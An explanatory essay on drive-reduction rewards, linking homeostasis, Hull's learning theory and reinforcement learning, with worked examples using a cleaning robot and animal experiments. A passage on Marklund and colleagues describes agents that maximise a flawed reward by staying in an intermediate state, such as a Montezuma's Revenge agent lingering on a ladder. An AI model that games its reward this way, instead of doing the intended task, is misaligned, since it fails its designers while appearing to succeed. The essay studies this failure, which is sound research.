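# Rewards for relieving a deficit, and how they distort learned value

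## Needs, drives, rewards and learned value

Animals, and some artificial agents, learn from rewards that depend on need. Food benefits a hungry animal more than a full one, so a learner can score an outcome by how much it reduces a deficit such as hunger, thirst or a low battery. Psychologists worked with this idea for much of the twentieth century. Neuroscientists now use it to model how the body's state shapes learning, and computer scientists build it into software agents and robots.

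A reward for relieving a deficit depends on the learner's starting state as well as on what it receives, and that can distort what it learns. For example, a starling might learn about one food source while hungry and another after it has eaten. Both deliver food after the same ten-second wait. When the bird later chooses between them, it prefers the source it met while hungry, whether or not it is hungry when choosing. Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, report this pattern in starlings and consistent results in pigeons, fish and grasshoppers. Their explanation is that the bird values each source while learning about it, when the same meal does more good if the bird is hungry. It then uses those values to choose, even though food from either source would now do it equal good.

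Designers of artificial agents face the same problem. An agent rewarded for relieving a need may come to value whatever was present when the need was large, or whatever lowers the measured need. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, asks whether such a reward stays tied to the task its designer intended.

### How rewards become values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn what to do from trial, error and reward. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) sets out the standard vocabulary, which a cleaning robot can illustrate. A *state* is the situation the robot is in, such as "in the hallway, battery at 40 percent". An *action* is something it can do there, such as driving to the charging dock or carrying on with the floor. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of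 taking each action in each state. After every action, the robot enters a new state and receives a *reward signal*, which is a single number.

The robot has to maximise the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that is three steps away counts as 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3. A *value function* gives the expected return from taking a certain action in a certain state. The robot has to estimate this function from experience, and these estimates are its *learned values*.

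One well-known way to make these estimates is Q-learning, which dates from 1989. After each action the agent revises one stored number:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in state s, r is the reward, and s′ is the next state. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest stored value of any action available in s′. The learning rate α, usually a small fraction, limits how far one experience moves the estimate. The expression in brackets is the *prediction error*, which is the reward received plus what the agent now expects, minus what it expected before.

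Suppose the robot's stored value for driving to the dock is 10. It docks, receives a reward of 20, and ends up in a state whose best action has a stored value of 5. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, this visit gives an estimate of 20 + 0.9 × 5, or 24.5. The prediction error is 14.5, and the stored value rises by a tenth of that, to 11.45. A second identical visit raises it to about 12.76. If nothing else changes, the value approaches 24.5 over further visits as the error shrinks towards zero.

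So the stored value reflects the size of the reward, but not necessarily the reason for its size. If the robot received a reward of 20 for docking because its battery was low, the stored value doesn't record that the battery was low, unless the battery level is part of how the robot describes its state. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) therefore divides the state into an internal part, which holds the variables the agent must regulate, and an external part, which describes the agent's situation in the world.

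### Homeostasis, setpoints and drive

None of this explains where the 20 came from. In most reinforcement learning, the designer decides what earns reward, and Yoshida and colleagues complain that this choice is more or less arbitrary in traditional models. An animal has no designer, so its reward signal has to arise inside its own nervous system.

*Homeostasis* is the process by which an organism keeps its internal conditions, such as temperature, glucose and water balance, within narrow bounds. The *setpoint* of a variable is the level that the organism, or a machine that regulates itself in a similar way, works to maintain. A *deficit*, or *need*, is the gap between the present level and the setpoint. The gap can run in either direction, so an overheated animal has a need just as a chilled one does. *Drive* is a single number that combines all the present deficits, and it is zero when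 every variable is at its setpoint. If someone is both cold and thirsty, both deficits contribute to the same drive.

*Relief* is a fall in drive. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines drive as the distance between the present internal state and the setpoint, and reward as the drive before an outcome minus the drive after it. This is the *drive-reduction reward*. The broader term *homeostatic reward* covers any reward that a designer or theorist computes from the level of deficits or from changes in them.

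The robot's reward of 20 is the drop in its drive. If the setpoint is a full battery, 100 percent, and drive is simply the gap between the setpoint and the current charge, then the drive at 40 percent is 60. Charging to 60 percent lowers the drive to 40, which gives a reward of 20. If the robot then uses up the charge it gained, its rewards along the way add up to −20, because a rise in drive gives a negative reward. Going past the setpoint also gives a negative reward. Yoshida and colleagues note that a meal that would reward a hungry animal has a negative reward for one already at or past its setpoint.

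Artificial needs do not have to copy the body closely. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026), the agents' motivational signal is a weighted sum of two terms, one that grows as the energy reserve runs down and one for time pressure.

Some physiologists doubt that setpoints exist. On the "settling point" view, a stable body weight or temperature is only the level at which opposing processes balance, and nothing in the body represents a target. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. Any system that settles at a level also has a function with its minimum there, and that function can serve as the drive. The mathematics therefore works on either view, but whether a brain computes such a function remains open.

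### Hull's theory and its return

The claim that relief is what reinforces behaviour comes from the Yale psychologist Clark Hull, who made it central to his 1943 book *Principles of Behavior*. Beach (1959), in *Clark Leonard Hull*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, ranks the book among the most influential on learning since Pavlov and Thorndike. Under its law of reinforcement, roughly, if an animal makes a response in the presence of a stimulus and a need diminishes straight afterwards, that stimulus becomes more likely to evoke the response again.

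Hull was less sure about what exactly has to diminish. *El refuerzo en los Principios de conducta de Clark L. Hull* (Gondra, 2006) traces his changes of position through the book and his notebooks. In one passage it is the need itself. At the end of the same chapter it is the "drive stimulus", the local sensation that goes with a need, such as hunger pangs, and in the formal postulate it is the need again. One difficulty was that digestion is too slow for a meal to reduce the body's need for food at the moment when the animal learns. Six years later, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries—1949*, Hull chose the sensation, defining what must fall as "the receptor discharge characteristic of a need". The choice matters for anyone who builds a learner on this principle, because rewarding a fall in the signal of a need is equivalent to rewarding a fall in the need only while the signal is accurate.

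In Hull's theory, drive also energised behaviour. Hull multiplied the strength of a habit by the drive, so even a well-practised response would be weak in a sated animal. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) explains that hunger, thirst and pain all contributed to one general drive, so any of them could in principle substitute for another. Early experiments partly supported this. Thirst, and even mild footshock, could maintain a response that animals had learned while hungry, but the substitution worked only within limits. Hull's drive was also not quite a distance from a setpoint, because in the 1949 version it peaks after about 59 hours without food and then declines as starvation weakens the animal.

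Two details of the 1949 postulates show that Hull's "habit" is far from a learned value in the modern sense. Habit strength grows with the number of reinforcements, while the amount of food enters the equation separately, as an incentive. A habit is therefore closer to a count of how often relief followed a response than to an estimate of how much reward to expect. Hull also added a corollary that a habit should weaken as the level of drive during testing diverges from the level during learning. By that rule, the starlings' preference should have shifted with their hunger at the time of the test, but it did not.

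Drive reduction was the dominant theory of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s but later lost support. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, gives most weight to 1960s experiments with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps regulate hunger and thirst. Rats worked eagerly to switch the current on, yet the same current made them start eating, drinking or mating. A theory that defines reward as a fall in drive can't explain a reward that appears to raise drive. Other evidence against the theory included the appeal of calorie-free saccharin and the weak effect of food or water that went straight to the stomach. Many researchers turned to incentive theories, in which hunger acts mainly by making food, and the cues that signal it, more attractive.

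The older view persists in accounts of addiction as an escape from withdrawal and in recent work on hunger neurons in mice. In one study that Berridge discusses, mice avoided a flavour that they had tasted while experimenters stimulated these neurons, which suggests that hunger is unpleasant and its end a relief. In another, however, mice worked to turn on the same kind of neurons.

Reinforcement learning revived drive reduction as a theory of learning when the two were combined. Hull had needed a separate corollary to explain why things that reduce no need, such as a light that predicts food, become rewarding. In Q-learning this follows from the update rule, which includes the value of the next state and so passes value back from the meal to whatever leads to it.

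Anticipation had been harder to explain. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) discuss an experiment in which animals received daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, each time after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Warming up at a normal temperature creates a deficit, so a theory based only on immediate relief cannot explain why an animal would learn to do it. An agent that maximises its return can learn it, because a small deviation now prevents a larger one later, and the paper's simulated agents did.

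### Relief, reward signal and learned value

This theory distinguishes relief, reward signal and learned value, which people conflate when they call an outcome "rewarding" in everyday speech. When the robot charges from 40 to 60 percent, the relief is the fall in drive from 60 to 40, which happens in the battery. The reward signal is the 20 that the learning algorithm receives. The learned value is the number that rose from 10 to 11.45, and it remains after the charge is used up.

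When a reward signal is based on an estimate of how much a deficit has been relieved, the reward can differ from the actual relief. For example, a robot with a faulty gauge would receive reward for charge it never took on. Keramati and Gutkin suppose that animals are always in a milder version of this situation, because digestion is slow and they have to estimate the nutritional effect of food from its taste and smell. The animal is rewarded according to this estimate, even if the food it swallowed has a different effect on its body.

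The learned value can be wrong even when the reward signal is exact, because it outlasts the conditions that produced it. Kacelnik and colleagues cite Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 remark that a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man. They point out that paupers can become rich and rich men poor, so it matters whether a choice reflects the chooser's current state or the state in which the chooser learned the option's value.

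Relief in the technical sense is a subtraction, and it can occur without any feeling of pleasure. In animals, pleasure and the effort to get a reward can also change independently. Berridge and colleagues removed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, from the brains of rats. The rats showed the same facial reactions to sweetness as before, the sign of what Berridge calls "liking", but no longer made any effort to eat. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats eat avidly, but they liked the food no more than usual. How hard an animal works for something is therefore poor evidence of how much the animal enjoys it.

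The value the robot has learned for docking can differ from the relief docking would bring now. Suppose that many visits on a low battery have raised this value to 24.5, and that the robot's description of its state leaves out the battery level. When it passes the dock fully charged, docking would bring no relief and a reward of zero, but the robot still uses the value of 24.5 to choose what to do. One visit without reward lowers the value only to 22.5.

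## What it means for relief to overstate value

The robot's stored value of 24.5 is too high compared with the benefit of docking when the battery is full. The same reward might not overstate value under a different comparison.

Relief can be judged by three standards. *Present benefit* is how much good an outcome does in the state where the agent chooses it. *Long-run drive* is the agent's total drive over time, and lower is better. The *aim* is whatever the signal exists to serve, such as a designer's task or an animal's reproductive success.

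Suppose two cleaning robots both have a battery setpoint of 100 percent. One returns to the dock whenever its battery falls to 80 percent, and charges to 100. The other lets its battery fall to 40 percent and charges only to 60. Each charge lowers drive by 20 and earns a reward of 20, which is exactly right as a measure of present benefit. But if the batteries drain and fill steadily, long-run drive averages 10 for the first robot and 50 for the second, despite the equal rewards. If the aim is clean floors, the second robot may even do better. Many batteries charge more slowly as they fill up, so it may spend less time at the dock and clean more floor.

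Overstating the value of relief does harm only when the reward signal makes relief look better, relative to the alternatives, than it is by the chosen measure. Doubling every reward does no harm, because it leaves the agent's ranking of its options unchanged.

### Can a reward signal be wrong?

A reward signal can misstate value only if value is something separate from the signal. On the *constitutive* reading of reward, it isn't, because maximising the signal is the agent's purpose. This reading is formally based on the "reward hypothesis", the claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to specify exactly what goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold.

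On the constitutive reading, learned values can still be wrong, because they are predictions of future reward. The robot's learned value of 24.5 is wrong in this way, but the reward of 20 that it received for charging can't have been too high.

On the *evidential* reading, the signal is fallible evidence of value, as a gauge reading is of a battery's charge. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues for this reading on the grounds that two demands on reward in humans and other animals conflict. Reward has to be simple enough for an innate signal to supply, but it also has to be what the agent is trying to achieve.

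If reward is just the innate signal from things like food and sex, science and love are only ways of triggering that signal, and the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that triggers it directly. But people regard such behaviour as pathological and can resist it on reflection. If reward is instead the achievement of acquired goals, such as one's children flourishing, it is hard to explain how anyone acquires those goals, because acquiring a goal looks like learning, and learning already needs a goal.

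De Font-Reaulx's solution separates the two roles. The signal updates the agent's values, while the agent aims at a hidden quantity that de Font-Reaulx calls *basic value*. In vision, similarly, the signal from the retina updates a person's sense of how far away an object is, but that sense is about the object, not the retina.

In the formal model, a parameter θ, hidden from the agent, determines uθ(s, a, s′), the basic value of taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. After each such step, the agent receives an observation o, whose probability depends on θ and on the step. An ideal agent would assign a probability to every possible θ and use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities after each observation. If its model is sound and the evidence isn't systematically misleading, its beliefs settle on the true θ.

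A simpler agent can reach the right values too. It treats the observation as its reward and applies an ordinary update of the kind that Q-learning uses. De Font-Reaulx gives a sufficient condition for its stored values to converge on the true ones, provided that it keeps a separate value for each state:

average of o, given s, a and s′ = uθ(s, a, s′)

The signal may be noisy, but it has to be right on average in each situation. De Font-Reaulx describes a failure in which healthy eating has basic value for an agent, but the agent's signal responds to sugar. More experience doesn't correct the agent's values, because the same error repeats at every meal.

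To avoid distorting learned value, estimates of relief must be right on average in each situation, not just across all situations. Suppose a gauge overstates relief by 5 when a robot's battery is low and understates it by 5 when the battery is nearly full. The errors may cancel over a day, but the robot still learns to overvalue docking when its battery is low.

The condition also has to hold for the situations that the learner can tell apart. Even when the signal is accurate, a robot that ignores its battery level learns only an average value for docking, taken over the levels at which it happened to dock.

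An agent may be unable to tell that its signal is biased. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* considers agents whose reward depends on states they can't perceive. Without further assumptions, learning is in general impossible for them, even in worlds without traps, where no mistake is irreversible. So the evidential reading allows a signal to be wrong, but the correction has to come from something else.

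Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, make the related proposal that people have beliefs about their own values and treat reward as evidence for those beliefs. Their example is someone eating escamoles for the first time. The taste is good, so the eater's estimate of the dish rises. On learning that escamoles are ant larvae, the eater feels disgust and the estimate falls. Learning that they are healthy raises it again without any reward, because the eater already values health. Finally, the eater reflects that people have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths. This aversion would produce disgust whatever the eater's values were, so the disgust is weak evidence about those values, and the eater partly reverses the downgrade.

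The same reasoning could correct for relief. Someone who eats at a restaurant after a day without food, and knows that any meal would taste wonderful then, can discount that pleasure when deciding whether to go back.

One objection is that such beliefs may not be about anything. Someone who tries a food and dislikes it has learned something about the food, but someone who outgrows a teenage ideal has arguably changed values without discovering any that were there before. De Font-Reaulx answers a similar objection by saying that basic value is only a quantity that plays a certain role in the mind. An imaginary man called Kurt could aim at holiness, and psychologists could explain his behaviour, even if nothing were holy. This answer defends the psychological explanation but leaves open whether anything makes Kurt's values accurate. If nothing does, no reward could overstate the value of his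 acts.

In a follow-up essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell propose an answer: a person's values are whatever consistent valuation most compactly describes that person's rewards. They accept that this is an empirical bet, since a person's rewards might not fit any consistent valuation well. One commenter objects that the proposal equates value with reward, citing rats that find salt unpleasant until they lack it and then find it rewarding. The commenter thinks it more insightful to say that the rats valued homeostasis all along. According to a reply, the proposal allows for this, because the rats do value homeostasis if a constant concern for it describes their rewards most compactly. By this test, a reward that rises with deprivation doesn't show that the animal's values have changed.

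Another commenter doubts that people really discount rewards by weighing evidence. Some people who take a drug call it wonderful, while others say it has hijacked their reward system. The commenter thinks which they say depends on whether they like the idea of themselves pursuing the drug, which is itself a matter of motivation. If so, a person who enjoys being hungry for success may never discount the pleasure of relief, however good the evidence against it.

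Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects the idea that reward expresses how good an outcome is. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. In these methods, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and the agent need not come to care about reward. On this view a reward can't overstate anything, but the yardsticks still apply to what the trained agent does.

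### Fitness and goals as yardsticks

For animals, the obvious candidate for the aim is evolutionary fitness. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the best reward function as the one whose learners achieve the highest expected fitness across the environments they might face, even if that function does not resemble fitness itself.

They tested this with simulated agents in a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. An agent's fitness rose by one for every time step it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a reward to every combination of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn by Q-learning over lifetimes of 75,000 steps.

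The best reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by 0.04. Every function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone also penalized thirst in this way, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. Some functions kept agents free of thirst far more of the time but still produced low fitness, because they rewarded not being thirsty so heavily that the agents ate too seldom.

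Any reward for drinking overstates the value of drinking when compared with fitness one step at a time. Yet agents with a small reward for drinking did better than agents without one. Judging a signal by its aim therefore requires looking at what agents achieve by learning from it, since agents can learn poorly from a signal that matches the aim at every step. The agents that drank too much show the opposite failure. Water did relieve their thirst, and they were seldom thirsty over their lifetimes, but the signal rewarded drinking more than was good for their fitness.

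People also pursue goals they have acquired during their lives. Juechems and Summerfield (2019) begin *Where does value come from?* with what they call the reward paradox, which is that an animal has no designer to score its behaviour. They propose that people acquire setpoints for goals such as financial stability and moral worth, alongside those for hunger and thirst. On this account, the value of an outcome is a drive-reduction reward that covers these goals as well as bodily needs.

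Some evidence comes from an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, tracked how much each choice evened out the two numbers, regardless of how many animals there were in total. Juechems and Summerfield call the evidence preliminary, partly because both animals ultimately counted as money.

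If value is progress towards a goal, any error must be in the goal or in the measurement of distance to it. Juechems and Summerfield cite taxi drivers who go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even when customers are plentiful. After a driver reaches the target, another fare brings no relief. Such a signal undervalues the fares that are easiest to get if the goal is to earn a good living over the year. Juechems and Summerfield also accept that relief can't explain everything people do, such as taking another bite of dessert when they are full.

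### When a reward treats a means as an end

Relief is often only a means to another goal. The designer of a cleaning robot wants clean floors, and rewards the robot for charging because a flat battery stops it from cleaning. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that slightly confusing a means with an end can lead an agent to perform as badly as possible.

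The example has three states. In the *common state*, the agent earns nothing, and each attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it reaches the *instrumental goal*, where it earns −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the *terminal goal*, where it earns a large reward M and returns to the common state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns 99 over 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose a faulty reward function gives 5 at the instrumental goal instead of −1. Under this function, moving on earns about 1.03 per step and staying at the instrumental goal earns 5, so an agent that maximises the faulty reward will stay there for good. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst average available.

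Marklund and colleagues call a reward function *conflated* if it is a mixture of the true reward and the value function. They prove that even a small share of the value function in the mixture traps the agent if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With the numbers above, a share of just over 2 percent is sufficient.

Such mixtures can arise when a system learns a reward function from human choices. People often choose a step because of where it leads, but a common learning method assumes they choose it for its immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data comparing single steps, this method learns the value function and treats it as the reward.

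Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some poorly rewarded state on the way to them is easy to revisit. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for instance, a player must climb a ladder to get a key, and completing the level ends the game. An agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and they think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases.

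Whether the result applies to relief depends on how the designer rewards it. Giving the robot a reward of 5 for every step it spends with a full battery nearly recreates the example. The robot can keep collecting that reward by sitting at the dock, but it can't clean the floor again until the floor is dirty.

The drive-reduction reward is different because it rewards a change in drive. Suppose the three-state agent gets a bonus of 5 each time it arrives at the instrumental goal, on top of the true reward of −1 per step. If it stays there, it gets the bonus once and then loses 1 at every step. If it keeps moving on, it gets about 1.02 per step, so the bonus does no harm. The danger returns if the agent can step back and arrive again without penalty. A robot could do this by running its battery down and recharging. If its reward also includes a penalty for the rise in drive, however, the gains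 and losses cancel.

Marklund and colleagues' result is therefore a serious reason for caution about rewards for being in a satisfied state, and about rewards for relief regardless of how the need arose. It is much weaker evidence against the full drive-reduction reward.

### Two philosophical arguments

The suspicion that people overrate relief goes back at least to Plato. In book IX of the *Republic*, Socrates argues that they mistake it for pleasure. He starts from the premise that pleasure and pain are opposites with a neutral state, a kind of rest, between them. He says that sick people call nothing more pleasant than health, although they hadn't known this before they fell ill. People in severe pain say the same about getting rid of it.

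In *The Republic*, Socrates argues that people who take the end of pain for pleasure have only returned to a neutral state. The same state seems painful when a pleasure ends. If both impressions were right, the state would be both pleasure and pain, but he says that something that is neither can't become both. These people are like those who compare black with grey because they don't know white. White stands for pleasure that isn't relief from pain, such as the pleasure of smells, which in his account follows no pain and leaves none behind.

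In terms of drive, the neutral state is the setpoint. A patient whose drive falls from 60 to 0 receives a reward of 60 and no further reward for staying well. The patient mistakenly credits health with the reward for recovering.

The best reply is that people can't be wrong about pleasure in this way. If patients feel pleasure when their pain stops, they have pleasure, whatever caused it. They are also right that health is better than illness, and they may be better placed to judge this than people who have forgotten what illness is like.

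This reply refutes the claim that the pleasure is unreal, but it doesn't justify the patients' claim that *nothing* is pleasanter than health. They are comparing health with everything else when the contrast with illness is strongest. Plato's argument is therefore better as a warning about what people infer from relief than as an account of what they feel.

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) asks whether it does any good to create a want and then satisfy it. He assumes that a world's value depends only on which preferences it contains and whether they are satisfied. He argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having that preference. He calls this *antifrustrationism*.

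Drive has the same structure, since its best possible level is zero and an agent with no needs is already at zero. Suppose an engineer gives a robot a new need for a warm charging mat and then warms the mat. The robot's drive rises, then falls back to where it was. A reward that counts only the fall makes this look like a gain, but by Fehige's principle the robot is no better off than before.

The strongest objection to antifrustrationism is that it makes a world with no preferences better than one full of happy people who each have a single minor disappointment. This follows because, on this view, satisfied preferences add nothing and frustrated ones make things worse. Many people find this conclusion impossible to accept. They can avoid it by rejecting Fehige's starting assumption and holding that enjoyment, knowledge or love is good in itself.

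A defender of Fehige can reply that existing people usually want their lives to contain such things, so a new interest often satisfies a preference they already had. That explains why taking up music can be good for an existing person, but it doesn't apply to the empty world, where nobody has any preferences.

Even if we reject antifrustrationism, relief is not a good measure of the benefit. Someone who develops a love of music and then goes to a concert may well be better off than before, but the gain comes from the music. A drive-reduction reward would count only the end of the craving to hear it.

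## The drive-reduction reward and how deprivation raises it

The cleaning robot's drive was the gap between its charge and a full battery. Twenty points of charge therefore earned a reward of 20, whether the battery started at 40 percent or at 80. But a sandwich seems to be more rewarding to someone who hasn't eaten all day than to someone who skipped a snack, and Keramati and Gutkin build this into their theory through the shape of the drive.

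### The definition

The theory describes the body at any moment by its internal state H, a list of levels (h₁, h₂, …) with one entry for each regulated variable, such as glucose or temperature. The setpoint H* is a list of the ideal levels. The drive turns the gap between the two lists into one number:

D(H) = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

For each variable, take the gap between the setpoint and the present level, ignore its sign, and raise it to the power n. Then add up the results and take the m-th root. The free parameters n and m control how steeply drive rises as the gaps grow. If both are 2, drive is the ordinary straight-line distance between H and H*. (Yoshida and colleagues swap the two letters.)

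An outcome such as a meal is a third list, K, which gives the amount it adds to each variable. It moves the internal state from H to H + K, and the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that discounts the future and maximises this reward also minimises its discounted drive.

### One meal at several levels of hunger

In a simple example, an animal needs only energy, and its drive is the square of its energy shortfall. This is the formula with n = 2 and m = 1. With one need, only the ratio of n to m matters, so n = 4 and m = 2 give the same drive. A meal supplies 2 units of energy.

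If the animal is 8 units short, the meal lowers its drive from 64 to 36, and the reward is 28. If it is 3 units short, drive falls from 9 to 1, for a reward of 8. An animal that is only 1 unit short ends up 1 unit over the setpoint. Its drive is 1 both before and after, so the reward is 0.

| Shortfall before the meal | Shortfall after | Reward, squared drive | Reward, linear drive |
|---|---|---|---|
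| 8 | 6 | 28 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | −4 | −2 |

The last column uses a drive equal to the shortfall, like the robot's. The reward for the meal is then 2 whenever the shortfall is at least 2. For the reward to grow with deprivation, the drive has to be curved, so that cutting the shortfall from 8 to 6 lowers the drive more than cutting it from 3 to 1.

The curve helps an agent with several needs attend to the most urgent one. Suppose an animal is 8 units short of food and 3 units short of water, and can have 2 units of either. If each need adds its squared shortfall to the drive, the reward is 28 for food and 8 for water, so the animal prefers food. With linear drives both rewards are 2, and it has no reason to choose food over water.

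Metoyer gives software agents a drive of this kind, the sum of three squared needs that each run from 0 to 1. If we ignore the small growth in needs at each step, completely relieving a need of 0.5 earns 0.25 and completely relieving a need of 1 earns 1, so doubling the need quadruples the reward. These needs can't fall below zero, however, so the agents never overshoot.

### Where the four properties come from

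Keramati and Gutkin list four properties of the reward that hold when n > m > 1 and the outcome leaves the variable below its setpoint. The reward grows with the size of the outcome and with deprivation, but each extra unit of the outcome adds less reward than the one before. The reward also shrinks when an unrelated need is high.

All four follow from the slope of the drive. Let x be the shortfall that the outcome relieves, k the amount it supplies, and S the sum inside the brackets of the drive formula. The slope is the rate at which drive rises with x:

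slope = (n/m) × x^(n−1) × S^(1/m − 1)

A meal moves the animal down this slope from x to x − k, and the reward is the total descent.

*Size of the outcome.* The slope is positive wherever there is a shortfall, so a larger meal reduces drive more and brings a larger reward. This holds for any positive n and m, as long as the meal doesn't overshoot.

*Deprivation.* The same meal earns more at a larger shortfall if the slope gets steeper as x grows. Differentiating the slope shows that it does so when

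(n − 1) × R + (n/m − 1) × xⁿ > 0

where R is the part of S that comes from the other needs. If n > m > 1, neither term is negative and the second is positive. With a single need R is zero, and the condition reduces to n > m. If n equals m, as in straight-line distance, a single need has a linear drive and deprivation makes no difference.

The same steepening makes the reward concave in the size of the outcome. For an animal 8 units short, the first unit of a meal lowers the squared drive by 15 and the second by 13. An agent that maximises its average reward will therefore avoid risk. A certain meal of 2 units gives a reward of 28, while a coin toss between 4 units and nothing gives 48 or 0, an average of 24.

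*Unrelated needs* enter the slope only through S^(1/m − 1). If m is greater than 1, the exponent is negative, so a larger S makes the slope shallower. With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal 3 units short of food gets a reward of 8 from the meal if it isn't thirsty. If it is also 3 units short of water, the meal lowers its drive from about 12.7 to 9.1, and the reward is only about 3.7. With n = 2 and m = 1, the reward is 8 in both cases, which is why Metoyer's agents get the same reward for relieving one need whatever the state of the others.

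In an earlier paper, *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, Keramati and Gutkin state the condition for the same formula as m > n > 2. That can't be right for a single need, because hunger would make food less rewarding. With m = 4 and n = 3, for example, the reward for the meal is about 0.9 at a shortfall of 8 and 1.3 at a shortfall of 3.

### Do animals' rewards have this shape?

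The evidence is best for the effects of reward size and deprivation. On a progressive-ratio schedule, an animal must make more responses for each reward than for the last, and the experimenter records when it gives up. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which rats kept responding longer when the rewards were larger and when they were hungrier.

Recordings of dopamine neurons come closer to measuring the reward signal itself, since many researchers think bursts of dopamine carry the prediction error. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) taught mice that one tone meant food was available and another meant water. After a night without food, the peak response was 7.6 standard deviations to the food tone and 4.6 to the water tone. After a night without water, the water tone produced the larger response,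 8.4 compared with 4.4 for the food tone.

This shows that need affects the signal, but not that the drive is curved. A linear drive also gives a meal less reward at the setpoint than below it, as the table shows. To detect the curve, an experimenter has to compare at least two levels of deprivation, both large enough that the outcome doesn't overshoot the setpoint. The progressive-ratio results are better evidence on whether the drive is curved, although they measure effort, not the reward signal.

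Experiments with salt provide evidence about the setpoint. Rats avoid strong salt solutions when their sodium is in balance and drink them eagerly when it is depleted. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, fitted a one-need version of the theory to rats' choices between salt solutions. Without further fitting to dopamine data, the model reproduced how dopamine responses to sodium rise with deprivation and fall with satiety.

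The effect of unrelated needs is less certain. In behavioural experiments, thirst weakens animals' responses for food and hunger weakens their responses for water. Hunger also inhibits sexual behaviour. But Mamaligas and colleagues found little sign of this competition in dopamine neurons. In mice that had free access to food and water, they activated neurons that promote hunger. The average response to the food tone rose from 2.4 to 6.1, while the response to the water tone fell from 1.9 to 1.5, which was not statistically significant. This is the result expected if m = 1, though a weak effect of m > 1 could look the same.

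In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) activated the same type of neuron and found that dopamine responses to food increased while those to cocaine decreased. This looks more like competition, but cocaine doesn't restore any variable in H, so the formula makes no clear prediction about it.

Risk aversion is the most disputed property. *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice* describes mice choosing between a safe and a risky lever that delivered the same amount of sucrose on average. Mice with free access to food and water chose the levers equally often, while mice deprived of either food or water preferred the safe lever. The squared drive doesn't predict this difference, because the coin toss lowers average reward by 4 units at any shortfall of 4 or more. A steeper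 drive, with n more than twice m, would make animals more risk-averse as they got hungrier, which fits the mice better.

Some birds do the opposite. According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, Caraco and colleagues found that yellow-eyed juncos avoided risk when they had energy to spare and sought it when they were short of energy. The usual explanation is that a starving animal should gamble if an average meal won't keep it alive. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* calls the support for this idea mixed. In that study, rats avoided risky patches when travel between patches was short, but not when it was long.

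The juncos' risk-seeking also challenges the prediction that deprivation makes food more rewarding, because with a single need, both this prediction and risk aversion depend on n > m. No choice of parameters can make hungry birds seek risk while also making food more rewarding to them as they get hungrier. The theory's best defence is that a hungry bird might gamble to avoid death, which would end all its future rewards, even if the immediate reward for food is concave.

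### Multiplying reward by need

Many models use a simpler rule, where the reward is a fixed value multiplied by the current need. In *Neural Networks With Motivation*, the simplest example multiplies the value of salt by −1 for a rat in sodium balance and by +1 for a rat on a low-sodium diet. *Reward Bases*, a model that learns a separate value for each type of reward, can set each multiplier in proportion to the gap between the setpoint and the current level.

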